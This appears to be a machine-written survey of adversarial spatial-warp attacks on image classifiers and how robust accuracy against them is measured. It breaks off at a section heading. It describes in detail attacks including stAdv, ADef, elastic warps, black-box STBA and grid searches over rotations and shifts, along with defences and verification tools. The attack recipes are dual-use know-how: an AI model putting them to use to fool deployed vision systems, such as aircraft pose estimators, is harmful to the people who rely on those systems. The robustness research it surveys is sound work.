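# How well defences against adversarial examples withstand spatial warping of images

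## Image warps as attacks, and what defending against them means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for what it shows, such as "panda", "stop sign" or the digit 7. Nearly all image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. The network receives the picture as a grid of numbers, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. It computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest score. Most experiments on the subject use MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). A network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

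*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a deliberately chosen change, too faint to see, can make a network that is highly accurate on clean images give an arbitrary wrong answer. It named such altered images "adversarial examples". *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) sets two conditions for an adversarial example. The classifier must give the altered image a different label from the original, and the two images must look alike to a person. The first condition is easy to check, but the second would need a formal account of human perception, so most researchers use a distance between pixel values instead.

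A pixel attack adds a small amount to the pixel values and keeps the size of the change below a limit, called the budget and usually written ε. The size is usually measured by one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using ℓ∞. Digital images often store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should not react to differences that small. They also explained how such small changes can do harm. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average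 size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs and ε = 0.007, the value in their ImageNet demonstration, the score rises by about a thousand times the average size of a weight.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states exactly what changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the defence. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) also ask for the attacker's goal, which may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, with access to the network's internals and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit images and see the answers. Gilmer and colleagues' main complaint is about the allowed changes. They looked for a real system whose attacker needed an undetectable change and found no compelling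 case. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will tolerate strange cropping or footage of a television screen, so the streamer can move the picture about and doesn't need faint noise.

### What pixel distance gets wrong

A spatial perturbation, or warp, moves the content of an image to new positions instead of adding to its pixel values. Pixel distance is a poor measure of how much a warp changes an image's appearance. If a 32 by 32 greyscale image of alternating black (0) and white (1) columns is shifted one pixel to the right, a person sees the same stripes, but every interior pixel has switched between black and white. The ℓ∞ change is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 change is about 32, which is also the most that 1,024 pixels allow.

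Photographs are a less extreme case than stripes. For a small displacement, the change at a pixel is roughly the displacement times the local slope of the brightness, so clear sky hardly changes and sharp edges change a great deal. In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) measured both displacement and pixel change for an attack that searches for small warps. Against ResNet-101, an ImageNet network, the largest displacement in each image averaged 0.56 pixels, and the ℓ∞ change averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. A common ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 2/255, or about 0.008, so the average change from these barely visible warps was about 24 times the budget.

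Pixel distance can also understate a change in what an image shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size left the goldfinch in place. A pixel budget large enough to allow ordinary warps would therefore also allow one object to be replaced with another.

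### How a warp is written down

A warp can be described in general by a flow field, which assigns a displacement vector to each pixel of the output. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses one in its attack, stAdv, which optimises a smooth flow field until the classifier errs. If the output pixel at (u, v) has the vector (Δu, Δv), it takes its value from the point (u + Δu, v + Δv) of the original image. The vectors point from the new image back to the original, which gives every output pixel exactly one value. If they pointed forward, two pixels could land on the same spot and leave a hole somewhere else.

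The source point usually falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation then mixes the four pixels around it, each weighted by its closeness:

x′(u, v) = Σ x(p, q) · (1 − |u + Δu − p|) · (1 − |v + Δv − q|)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the warped one, and the sum runs over the four neighbouring pixels (p, q). For example, a point a quarter of the way along a row from a pixel of value 10 to one of value 50 gets the value 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. If the pixels directly below those two have values 30 and 70, the matching point in that row gets 40, and a point halfway between the two rows gets 30.

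The interpolated brightness varies smoothly as the source point moves between pixels, so it has a slope with respect to the displacement (40 units of brightness per pixel in the single-row example). *Spatial Transformer Networks* (Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues, 2015) used this property to put warps inside a network and train through them. Attackers use the same slopes to work out which way to push each pixel. Interpolation also means that a warp by a fraction of a pixel always blurs the image a little. If the black and white stripes shift by half a pixel, every interior pixel becomes the average of a 0 and a 1, and the stripes become an even grey.

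A warp also needs a rule for pixels near the border whose source point lies outside the image. Engstrom and colleagues fill these pixels with black. Alaifari and colleagues allow only flow fields that stay inside the image. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, crop their test images from larger ones, so that a shift brings in a new strip of the real scene, as happens when a camera turns slightly.

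### Three numbers or thousands

Some warps need very few numbers. A rotation-translation attack has three: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, it moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Affine warps, which can include scaling and shear (the slant that turns a square into a parallelogram), are described by six numbers. Perspective warps, which change a flat picture as if the viewer had moved, need eight.

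A dense warp has a separate displacement for every pixel, which takes 2,048 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image and 178,802 for a 299 by 299 ImageNet image. Thin-plate splines, which bend the whole image to follow a set of control points, fall between dense warps and warps defined by three numbers. An attacker can try a fine grid of values for three numbers, but needs optimisation to search over thousands of them.

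Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) point out in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* that every rotation or shift is also a flow field. However, a defence against dense warps with realistic budgets doesn't cover rotations. Ruoss and colleagues limit a dense warp with two numbers: δ, the furthest that any pixel may move, and γ, the most that the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ. They need the second limit because a small δ alone lets each pixel move independently, and even independent moves of one pixel visibly break up an image. A plain shift has γ = 0, since all pixels move together. A rotation by 30 degrees moves a pixel 100 places from the centre by about 52 places, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by up to half a pixel. A dense budget of a pixel or two therefore excludes that rotation, and the rotation budget excludes all the local bends that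 stAdv produces. Because the two sets of warps overlap very little, a network that withstands one set can still fail on the other.

The measured size of a warp depends on how the warp is described, as *DeformRS* (2021), a method for proving robustness, points out for small shifts. A two-pixel shift has size 2 when it is described by a pair of shift parameters. The same shift written as a flow field on a 32 by 32 image becomes 1,024 vectors of length 2, and the Euclidean length of the whole list is 64.

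### What a defence tries to achieve

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the goal of defence its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. Write θ now for the network's parameters, L for the loss (a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse), W for the set of warps in the threat model and T(x; w) for image x after warp w. Adapted to warps, the problem is

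minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over w in W of L(θ, T(x; w), y) ]

where y is the correct label of x. The inner maximisation is the attacker's job: find the warp that hurts most. The outer minimisation is the defender's: choose parameters for which even that warp does little harm. Adversarial training alternates between the two, attacking the training images afresh as the network learns. In the original version the inner problem adds a change to the pixel values, and the set of allowed changes is an ℓ∞ ball. Mądry and colleagues left broader notions of similarity to later research.

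Robust accuracy measures the outcome. For a classifier f and n test images,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σ min over w in W of 1[ f(T(xᵢ; w)) = yᵢ ]

The bracket is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when wrong, so an image counts only if the network gets it right under every warp in W. In practice, evaluators take the minimum over the warps they try, so a weak search makes robust accuracy look too high. Engstrom and colleagues tried a grid of rotations up to 30 degrees and shifts up to about 10% of the image size on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Its clean accuracy was 93% and its robust accuracy was 3%.

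W, the set of allowed image changes, appears in both training and testing, and the two sets can differ. A small loss in the min-max problem is a guarantee only for the set used in that problem. If that set is an ℓ∞ ball with a budget of 2/255, the guarantee doesn't cover shifting the stripes by one pixel.

Later networks withstand small shifts better but are still vulnerable. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that a fixed one-pixel shift, not chosen to cause an error, fooled the networks of the time about 30% of the time. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge image collection, and let an adversary pick the shift. One pixel changed the label of about 7% of images, and nine pixels changed 16%. The model's internal description of the image was less stable than its labels. For 38% of images,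 a one-pixel shift changed which other picture had the most similar description.

Evidence on newer systems is indirect. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text could tell that one picture was a rotated copy of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of photographs rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, but 85% of sketches rotated by the same angles. It recognised 70% of handwritten characters from 50 scripts when they were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees. No attacker chose these angles, and matching two pictures is a different task from identifying what one shows. The results still give reason to doubt that scale alone has taught models to ignore rotation.

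Defences fall into six families. Training against pixel noise solves the min-max problem for an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball, in the hope that some of the resistance carries over to warps. Training on warps includes warps in the inner maximisation. Output stabilisation penalises a network during training when changes to the input alter its logits too much, with the aim of resisting attacks not used in training. Built-in invariance means designing the network so that moving the input leaves the output unchanged, often with equivariant layers, whose outputs move in step with their inputs. Purification passes the image through a generative model meant to remove the attacker's changes before classification. Certification proves, for individual images, that no warp within a budget causes an error, and the certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep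 Learning* (2025) criticises defences against geometric and other natural changes because they tend to exploit properties of one transformation and so offer no method that works across many.

### When a warp changes the right answer

Both formulas keep the label y fixed when the image is warped, which assumes that the warp doesn't change the true label. This is false for some warps. A 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9, so a classifier that still labels it "6" is wrong. *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals* (2021) calls a task invariant under a set of transformations if every transformation in the set preserves the true label of every image. Digit recognition meets this condition only for small rotations, while most photographs of dogs keep their label under any rotation. The permissible range of warps therefore depends on the task, not the network.

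Too much invariance can measurably worsen results. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) reports that two methods for grouping rotated MNIST digits without labels did badly on 6 and 9. Both improved markedly once the experimenters removed the 9s from the data.

Tramèr and colleagues show that the standard score can mislead badly when the budget is too large. They compare the classifier with an oracle, the label people would give the altered image. One MNIST network was proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under every pixel change up to an ℓ∞ size of 0.4. Within that budget, the researchers altered digits so that people read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human readers on 60% of the images altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The same reasoning applies directly to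 warps. If W includes half-turns, a network scores higher on robust accuracy when it labels an upside-down 6 as a 6, even though people would read it as a 9.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) replaces the pixel norm with a learned distance that compares the internal activations of a neural network, which track human judgements of similarity fairly well. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that any distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would already solve the classification task, since one could label a new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. Researchers therefore have to choose the attack budget by judgement. Engstrom and colleagues limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to 10% to keep the warped images visually similar to the originals, and a 6 rotated by 30 degrees is still clearly a 6. Shifts can also make a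 label wrong by pushing the object out of the frame, so Shifman and Weiss tested only on images whose object stayed fully visible in every crop.

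## How adversarial warps are found

To find an adversarial warp, an attacker solves the inner half of the min-max problem. The best search method depends on how many numbers describe the warp and whether the attacker can compute gradients, the rates at which the network's output changes with each input. Computing them normally requires access to the network's internals.

### Rotations and shifts

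A rotation-translation attack has only three parameters, the angle θ and the shifts δu and δv. Engstrom and colleagues use three methods to search for the values that maximise the network's loss on the warped image.

The first search follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts. It begins at a random point and takes 200 uphill steps, each scaled to 1% of the parameter range. If a step leaves the allowed range, the attacker moves the values back inside.

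A grid search tries every combination of evenly spaced rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues use 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, for a total of 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 warps per image. On CIFAR-10, where the limits are 30 degrees and 3 pixels, neighbouring grid points are 2 degrees or 1.5 pixels apart. On ImageNet, the shift limit is 24 pixels and neighbouring shifts are 12 pixels apart, so even this search can miss an adversarial warp that lies between grid points.

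Worst-of-k, the search that takes the least compute, draws k warps at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. If 10% of the allowed warps of an image fool the network, ten draws will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Only the gradient search requires access to the network's internals. For the other two, the attacker needs only the network's outputs on warped images. The grid search is also by far the strongest of the three, because the loss has many local peaks where gradient steps get stuck. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, also searches for warps without gradients. According to *Perturbations Are Not Enough* (Zhao, Le and colleagues, 2019), it generates rotated and shifted candidates and picks the most damaging one.

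### The smallest geometric change

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, look for the smallest transformation that changes the network's predicted label, without setting a range in advance. Their algorithm, ManiFool, handles rotations, shifts, scaling, shear and perspective warps, which have eight parameters.

The gradient with respect to the pixels describes the most damaging pixel change, but hardly any pixel changes are rotations or shifts. ManiFool therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that a geometric change can produce. For rotations and shifts, it calculates how every pixel would change if the image turned slightly, moved slightly sideways or moved slightly up. It then finds the mixture of these three patterns that best fits the damaging pixel change and applies the corresponding transformation. The algorithm repeats this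 from the new image until the label changes, and the attack is the combination of all the steps. With many classes, the attacker runs the procedure once for each of the most likely wrong labels and keeps the smallest transformation.

"Smallest" needs a definition, since there is no natural way to add degrees of rotation to pixels of shift. Kanbak and colleagues treat the warp as a sequence of small steps and add up the pixel change from each step to the next. The size of the transformation is the smallest total any such sequence can give, divided by the norm of the original image. This size depends on the image. For example, rotating a plain disc about its centre has size zero. Engstrom and colleagues find the measure harder to interpret than a range of angles and shifts. They also question how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum, since it follows gradients over the same bumpy loss.

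### stAdv and its smoothness penalty

No grid can cover a dense flow field. With only two possible values for each of the 2,048 numbers in a CIFAR-10 field, there would be 2²⁰⁴⁸ combinations. Xiao and colleagues therefore use gradients to optimise all the displacements at once. Write F for the flow field, x′ for the warped image, zᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the wrong label that the attacker wants. stAdv solves

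minimise over F: L_adv(F) + τ · L_flow(F)

L_adv(F) = max( max over i ≠ t of zᵢ(x′) − z_t(x′), 0 )

L_flow(F) = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

The adversarial loss L_adv is the amount by which the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the target class's logit. It falls to zero once the target has the highest logit, so raising the target's logit further does not reduce the loss. The second term, L_flow, sums the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, and minimising it keeps the warp smooth.

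The weight τ, which Xiao and colleagues set to 0.05 in their main experiments, determines how much L_flow counts relative to the other term. Suppose one pixel moves by a distance of 1 while its four neighbours stay still. The double sum counts each of the four pairs twice, so L_flow rises by 8 and adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 to the total loss. The move therefore lowers the total only if it cuts the other class's lead by more than 0.4. L_flow penalises only differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so moving the whole image by ten pixels adds nothing to it.

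Xiao and colleagues minimise the objective with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients to choose better steps. On undefended networks, the attack reached its target label for 99.95% to 100% of images on three MNIST networks, and for 99.56% and 98.84% on two CIFAR-10 networks. These rates show that a fooling warp nearly always exists, but they don't show how small such a warp can be, because the attack set no limit on displacement.

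The optimised flows are largest near edges, where a small displacement changes pixel values most. If a pixel of value 100 has a neighbour of value 180, moving halfway towards it changes the value by 40, five times the usual CIFAR-10 noise limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale. Pixel noise works just as well in flat areas, so an attacker who combines noise with a warp can produce images that neither method could produce alone. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*.

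To test whether people notice the warps, Xiao and colleagues made 600 attacked images from ImageNet-style photographs. They tried values of τ from 0.0005 to 0.05 to find the least deformation that still fooled the network. They then showed each attacked image beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. In 2,740 judgements, 93 viewers chose the attacked image 47% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2 points, slightly below the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. These images were 299 pixels wide, and the result may not hold for 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images, where a one-pixel displacement covers a much larger part of the object.

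### From a penalty to a budget

Measuring robust accuracy requires a fixed set of allowed warps, which the original stAdv doesn't have. Jordan and colleagues supplied one by capping the displacement. No pixel of a CIFAR-10 image may take its value from more than 1.6 pixels away horizontally or vertically, or about 2.3 pixels diagonally. After every optimisation step, the attacker cuts any larger displacement back to the limit. Within this limit, the attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy from 92.4% to 1.75%.

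The same network kept 56% accuracy against rotations of up to 7.5 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3.2 pixels. A dense field can warp an image in far more ways, which probably explains much of the difference. But Jordan and colleagues searched for the rotations and shifts with gradient steps, the method that Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable, so a grid search might well have reduced accuracy below 56%.

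Jordan and colleagues kept the smoothness penalty alongside the new cap, with the same weight of 0.05. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) explains why the two are combined. Its attack shifts an image's colours instead of its pixels' positions, but it also needs each colour's shift to be limited and similar colours to shift in similar ways. The attacker can enforce the cap by clipping each shift separately. Smoothness links each shift to its neighbours and is hard to enforce directly, so Laidlaw and Feizi used a penalty much like that of Xiao and colleagues.

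The capped stAdv therefore strictly limits displacement but only penalises a lack of smoothness. In the notation of Ruoss and colleagues, it has a δ but no γ. A ragged warp that stays under the cap can still count as a success if it fools the classifier well enough to outweigh the smoothness penalty.

The usual cap is now written as 0.05, which is easy to confuse with the penalty weight of the same value. If 0.05 is a share of the image's width, it equals Jordan and colleagues' 1.6 pixels on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image and 11.2 pixels on a 224-pixel image. However, the original spatial transformer and PyTorch's image-sampling function measure positions from −1 to 1, which makes the image 2 units wide. On that scale, 0.05 equals only 0.8 pixels on the smaller image and 5.6 on the larger. Two robust accuracies reported "at 0.05" with no unit may therefore not be comparable, because their budgets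 could differ by a factor of two.

Researchers can also choose a cap by how visible its warps are. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tested stAdv and six other attacks at three caps each. Viewers saw the original and the attacked photograph one after the other, each for a second, and said whether they were the same. The researchers measured visibility as the share of pairs that viewers called different, and used it to match caps across attacks. Viewers called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so even an invisible warp would score slightly above zero. The warps had been optimised against networks trained to resist stAdv, so they may be stronger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

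### Smoothing with a filter

Two other dense attacks get smooth warps by blurring the displacements instead of penalising their differences. ADef, the attack of Alaifari and colleagues, adapts an earlier pixel attack called DeepFool. At each pixel it multiplies two quantities: the sensitivity of the network's scores to that pixel's value, and the local slope of the image. The product D(p) is the rate at which moving the content at pixel p helps a chosen wrong label. If the correct label leads by an amount g, the smallest field (in total squared displacement) that should close the gap is

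displacement at p = g · D(p) / Σ |D|²

For example, suppose the lead is 10 and only two pixels can move, with rates 3 and 1. The squared rates sum to 10, so the pixels move by 3 and 1. Their contributions are 3 × 3 = 9 and 1 × 1 = 1, which together reduce the lead to zero.

ADef then blurs the field with a Gaussian filter, which averages each displacement with those around it, and rescales the result so that it should still close the gap. The formula treats the network's scores as a linear function of the displacements, which is only roughly true, so ADef warps the image, recomputes everything and repeats until the label changes. This took four to seven rounds on average.

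Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the label and moved no pixel by more than 3 pixels. ADef fooled two MNIST networks on 99.85% and 99.51% of the images they had classified correctly, and two ImageNet networks on 98.94% and 99.78%. The 3-pixel limit is about 11% of the width of an MNIST image but only about 1% of the width of an ImageNet image. The largest displacement in an image averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and 0.6 on ImageNet, which makes it roughly 20 times as large on MNIST relative to image width.

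The elastic attack includes the blur in its definition of the warp. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests networks on attacks they didn't meet in training. The attacker chooses a raw field in which no displacement exceeds ε pixels in either direction, then smooths it with a Gaussian filter. For a 224-pixel image, the filter is 25 pixels wide and has a standard deviation of about 3. The attacker adjusts the raw field by gradient steps, always filtering it before warping the image.

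Because the filter only takes averages, the smoothed displacements also stay within ε. The filter also puts a firm limit on roughness, which the capped stAdv lacks. Even if the raw field jumps from −ε to ε between two pixels, neighbouring smoothed displacements differ by at most about 0.27ε in each direction. However, the elastic attack is harder to optimise. Kang and colleagues used 30 steps per image when training on elastic warps, compared with 10 for their other attacks. For testing, they used 200 steps and aimed each attack at a randomly chosen wrong label.

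### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can only send images to a network can still optimise a dense flow field by estimating the gradient from the network's answers. Liu, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *STBA*, do this in the following steps:

1. Blur the image slightly and subtract the blurred copy, which separates the fine detail from the smooth background.
2. Take a current best flow field and create a batch of random variations on it.
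3. Warp only the fine detail with each variation, add the background back, and submit the results to the network.
4. Compute a loss for each from the returned class scores, using an adversarial term and a smoothness penalty like those of stAdv.
5. Move the best field towards the variations with low loss and away from those with high loss, then repeat until the label changes or the queries run out.

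The displacement cap starts small and grows during the search, so the attacker tries gentle warps first. With at most 1,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on between 95.87% and 100% of images for sixteen normally trained networks across four datasets. With 10,000 queries, the lowest rate was 99.98%. The gradient estimates must be rough at 1,000 queries, since a CIFAR-10 displacement field contains 2,048 numbers, but any warp that fools the network is enough.

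STBA moves an image's fine detail but leaves the background in place. In general, no flow field applied to the whole image would give the same result, so fooling a network with STBA doesn't prove that an ordinary warp of the same size would fool it. The attack also needs the network's class scores, so it can't be used against a service that returns only a label.

Another way to save effort is to train a network to produce the attacks. Zhao and colleagues' SdpAdv uses one network that takes an image and outputs the six numbers of an affine warp, and a second that adds pixel noise to the warped image. Once trained, the pair attacks a new image in a single pass, without querying the classifier. Training requires the classifier or a good substitute in practice, because both networks learn from the gradient of the classifier's loss, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as needing only the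 classifier's predicted probabilities. The warp let them use less noise. On MNIST, SdpAdv brought accuracy below 5% with a noise budget of 0.1, while a standard noise-only attack did so with a budget of 0.3.

### How the attacks compare

| Attack | Numbers to choose | What keeps the warp smooth | Limit on size | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation-translation, grid or random | 3 | The image moves rigidly | Range of angles and shifts | Answers only |
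| Rotation-translation, gradient | 3 | The image moves rigidly | Range of angles and shifts | Gradients |
| ManiFool | Up to 8 | Only geometric changes allowed | None; seeks the smallest | Gradients |
| SdpAdv | 6, plus pixel noise | Only affine warps allowed | Distance from the "no change" warp; noise budget | Gradients in training, nothing afterwards |
| stAdv, original | 2 per pixel | Penalty | None | Gradients |
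| stAdv, capped | 2 per pixel | Penalty | Largest displacement, usually 0.05 | Gradients |
| ADef | 2 per pixel | Gaussian filter | 3 pixels, checked at the end | Gradients |
| Elastic | 2 per pixel | Gaussian filter | Largest displacement | Gradients |
| STBA | 2 per pixel, fine detail only | Penalty | Largest displacement, which grows | Class scores |

stAdv, ADef and STBA all fool undefended networks nearly every time, but this says little about which is strongest, since each works under a different limit.

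## How robust accuracy against warps is measured

Evaluators can try only some of the allowed warps, so they count an image as robust if they miss every warp that would make the model misclassify it. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better search can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

A gradient search usually comes close to the worst-case pixel attack on an ordinary network, so it overstates robust accuracy only slightly. The same kind of search over rotations and shifts can overstate it by 60 percentage points.

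### Four searches on the same networks

Engstrom and colleagues measured this gap in 2017 by comparing their grid of 775 rotations and shifts with searches that needed less computation, using ordinary networks. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network still labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Unaltered images | One random warp | Gradient search | Worst of 10 random warps | Grid of 775 |
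|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps per image lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random warp did. An evaluator who ran only the gradient search would have reported that the network withstood the attack on most images, but a grid search found a warp that fooled it on almost every image.

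A gradient search can miss the worst warp because it climbs from its starting point only until no small step raises the loss further. In pixel attacks, the starting point hardly matters because different climbs tend to end at similarly high peaks. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift of the image, they found many separate peaks of low loss. MNIST networks had fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that fool a network also don't form one continuous range, so it can be wrong at 12 degrees and right again at 16.

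Random tries avoid this problem because each one is independent, but they can easily miss a rare warp that fools the network. If only 5% of the allowed warps fool the network on an image, ten tries find one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A worst-of-10 test would therefore wrongly count about 60% of such images as robust. It would take 59 tries to bring that share below 5%.

Real images differ widely in how many warps fool the network. On CIFAR-10, one random warp cut accuracy by about a third, and the worst of ten cut it to 20%. If a third of the warps fooled the network on every image, the worst of ten would have left an accuracy of about 1%, so many images must have only a few damaging warps. A worst-of-10 test is less reliable when a defence removes most, but not all, of an image's damaging warps.

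A weak search can also rank networks in the wrong order. Under the gradient search, a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ noise kept 33.2% accuracy, while the ordinary network kept 62.7%. Under the grid search, it kept 6.0%, more than the ordinary network's 2.8%.

One of the gradient search results can't be a true worst case. An ImageNet network trained on random warps scored 65.96% on unaltered images and 66.05% under attack, but a worst-case attack can't raise accuracy, because the attacker could leave every image unaltered. The gradient search starts from a random warp, and this network scored higher on random warps (68.6%) than on unaltered images. Evaluators can avoid such a result by including the unaltered image among the candidates, as the grid search does.

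### Searching the whole range

The grid's figures are also upper bounds, since a damaging warp may lie between two grid points. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeoRobust, a tool that estimates how bad the warps between the tested points could be. The tool assumes that the network's output is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that, for some fixed number K, changing the warp's parameters by a distance d changes the output by at most K × d.

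GeoRobust tracks the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The network misclassifies the image when the margin falls below zero. Suppose the margin is 4 at the centre of a box of possible warps, and no warp in the box is more than 1 unit from the centre. If the margin can change by at most K = 3 per unit, it stays at or above 1 throughout the box, so no warp there fools the network. If K is 5, the margin could fall to −1, so GeoRobust has to search the box more closely.

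K is very hard to calculate for a large network, so GeoRobust adapts DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm from 1993 that works without it:

1. Treat the whole range of parameters as one box and test the warp at its centre.
2. Split the box into thirds along its longest sides and test the centres of the new boxes.
3. Select the boxes that could contain the lowest margin for some value of K. These either have a low margin at the centre or are still large and little explored.
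4. Split the selected boxes and repeat.

The algorithm eventually splits every box, down to any size limit the user sets, so it can't get stuck permanently at a poor local peak. It also needs only the network's outputs.

Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on an ImageNet network with 74% clean accuracy, combining rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and 10% scaling. GeoRobust and a grid search both reduced accuracy to 46%, and random tries reduced it to 49%. GeoRobust's advantage over a thorough grid is that it also estimates the lowest margin that could lie between the tested warps. For a Swin transformer, 34.6% of images were still classified correctly under the worst warp found, but only 13.2% had an estimated margin above zero throughout the range. For a large BEiT network, the two figures were much closer, at 65.6% and 58.2%. The lower figure is not a proof, because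 GeoRobust estimates K from the steepest slope it has found so far, and the true slope may be steeper somewhere else.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) applies GeoRobust to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a picture of the runway. A neural network locates the runway's four corners, and a geometric solver calculates the position from them. The attacker may rotate the picture, as if the aircraft were banking, and change its contrast. The system counts as withstanding the attack on an image if the position error stays within 1,000 metres. Without an attack, the median error was about 200 metres.

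The comparison used a version of APGD, the gradient search in the standard pixel-attack suite AutoAttack, adapted to adjust the angle and contrast instead of the pixels. On 100 images, APGD did no better than trying random values when only the angle could change, and worse when the contrast could change too. GeoRobust found the most failures at every angle limit from 2 to 30 degrees. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median error levelled off near 500 metres under APGD but passed 1,000 metres under GeoRobust within two seconds of computing per image.

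Theau and Ducoffe also report that GeoRobust eliminated over 80% of the search range within ten rounds. This is probably an overstatement, because the 80% consists of boxes that DIRECT had not yet selected but can return to later. The convergence guarantee also requires the error to change smoothly with the angle, but the error jumps to a fixed penalty of 5,000 metres when the network misses the runway. The method does not cover shifts because they can also cause sudden changes, by making the network switch from one detected object to another.

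### Steps and restarts for flow fields

A flow field has too many parameters for a grid or GeoRobust to cover. Wang and colleagues' bound on GeoRobust's remaining error after T rounds with n parameters is K × (T + 1)^(−1/n), so halving the bound takes about 2ⁿ times as many rounds. A rotation (one parameter) needs twice as many, a rotation with two shifts (three parameters) needs 8 times as many, and a CIFAR-10 flow field (2,048 parameters) needs 2²⁰⁴⁸ times as many.

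Evaluators therefore go back to gradient searches such as stAdv, which work much better on flow fields than on rotations. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that a bumpy loss is such an obstacle for rotations because they have so few parameters. A flow field has thousands of displacements to adjust, which gives a search many more ways around a low peak in the loss. But no exhaustive search exists to confirm that the gradient search has come close to the worst case on a defended network, so evaluators have to rely on indirect checks.

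One check on an attack is to add steps until the loss stops rising. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps to attack small images of clothing with pixel noise, and the loss levelled off before the last step. Warps can need many more steps. Kang and colleagues used 200 for elastic warps.

Another check is to restart the search from several random points and keep the worst result for each image, as Durgule did with three restarts. If each restart independently had a 50% chance of fooling the network on any given image, average accuracy would be 50%, but the network would classify only 0.5³ = 12.5% of images correctly in all three. Real restarts are not independent, so the true figure would lie between the two, and the average would still overstate robust accuracy.

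Evaluators should also raise the budget. Kang and colleagues found that a network trained against ℓ2 noise seemed to resist elastic warps well at small budgets, but its accuracy collapsed at larger ones. Testing only at a small budget would have suggested that resistance to noise had carried over to warps.

### Padding, blur and units

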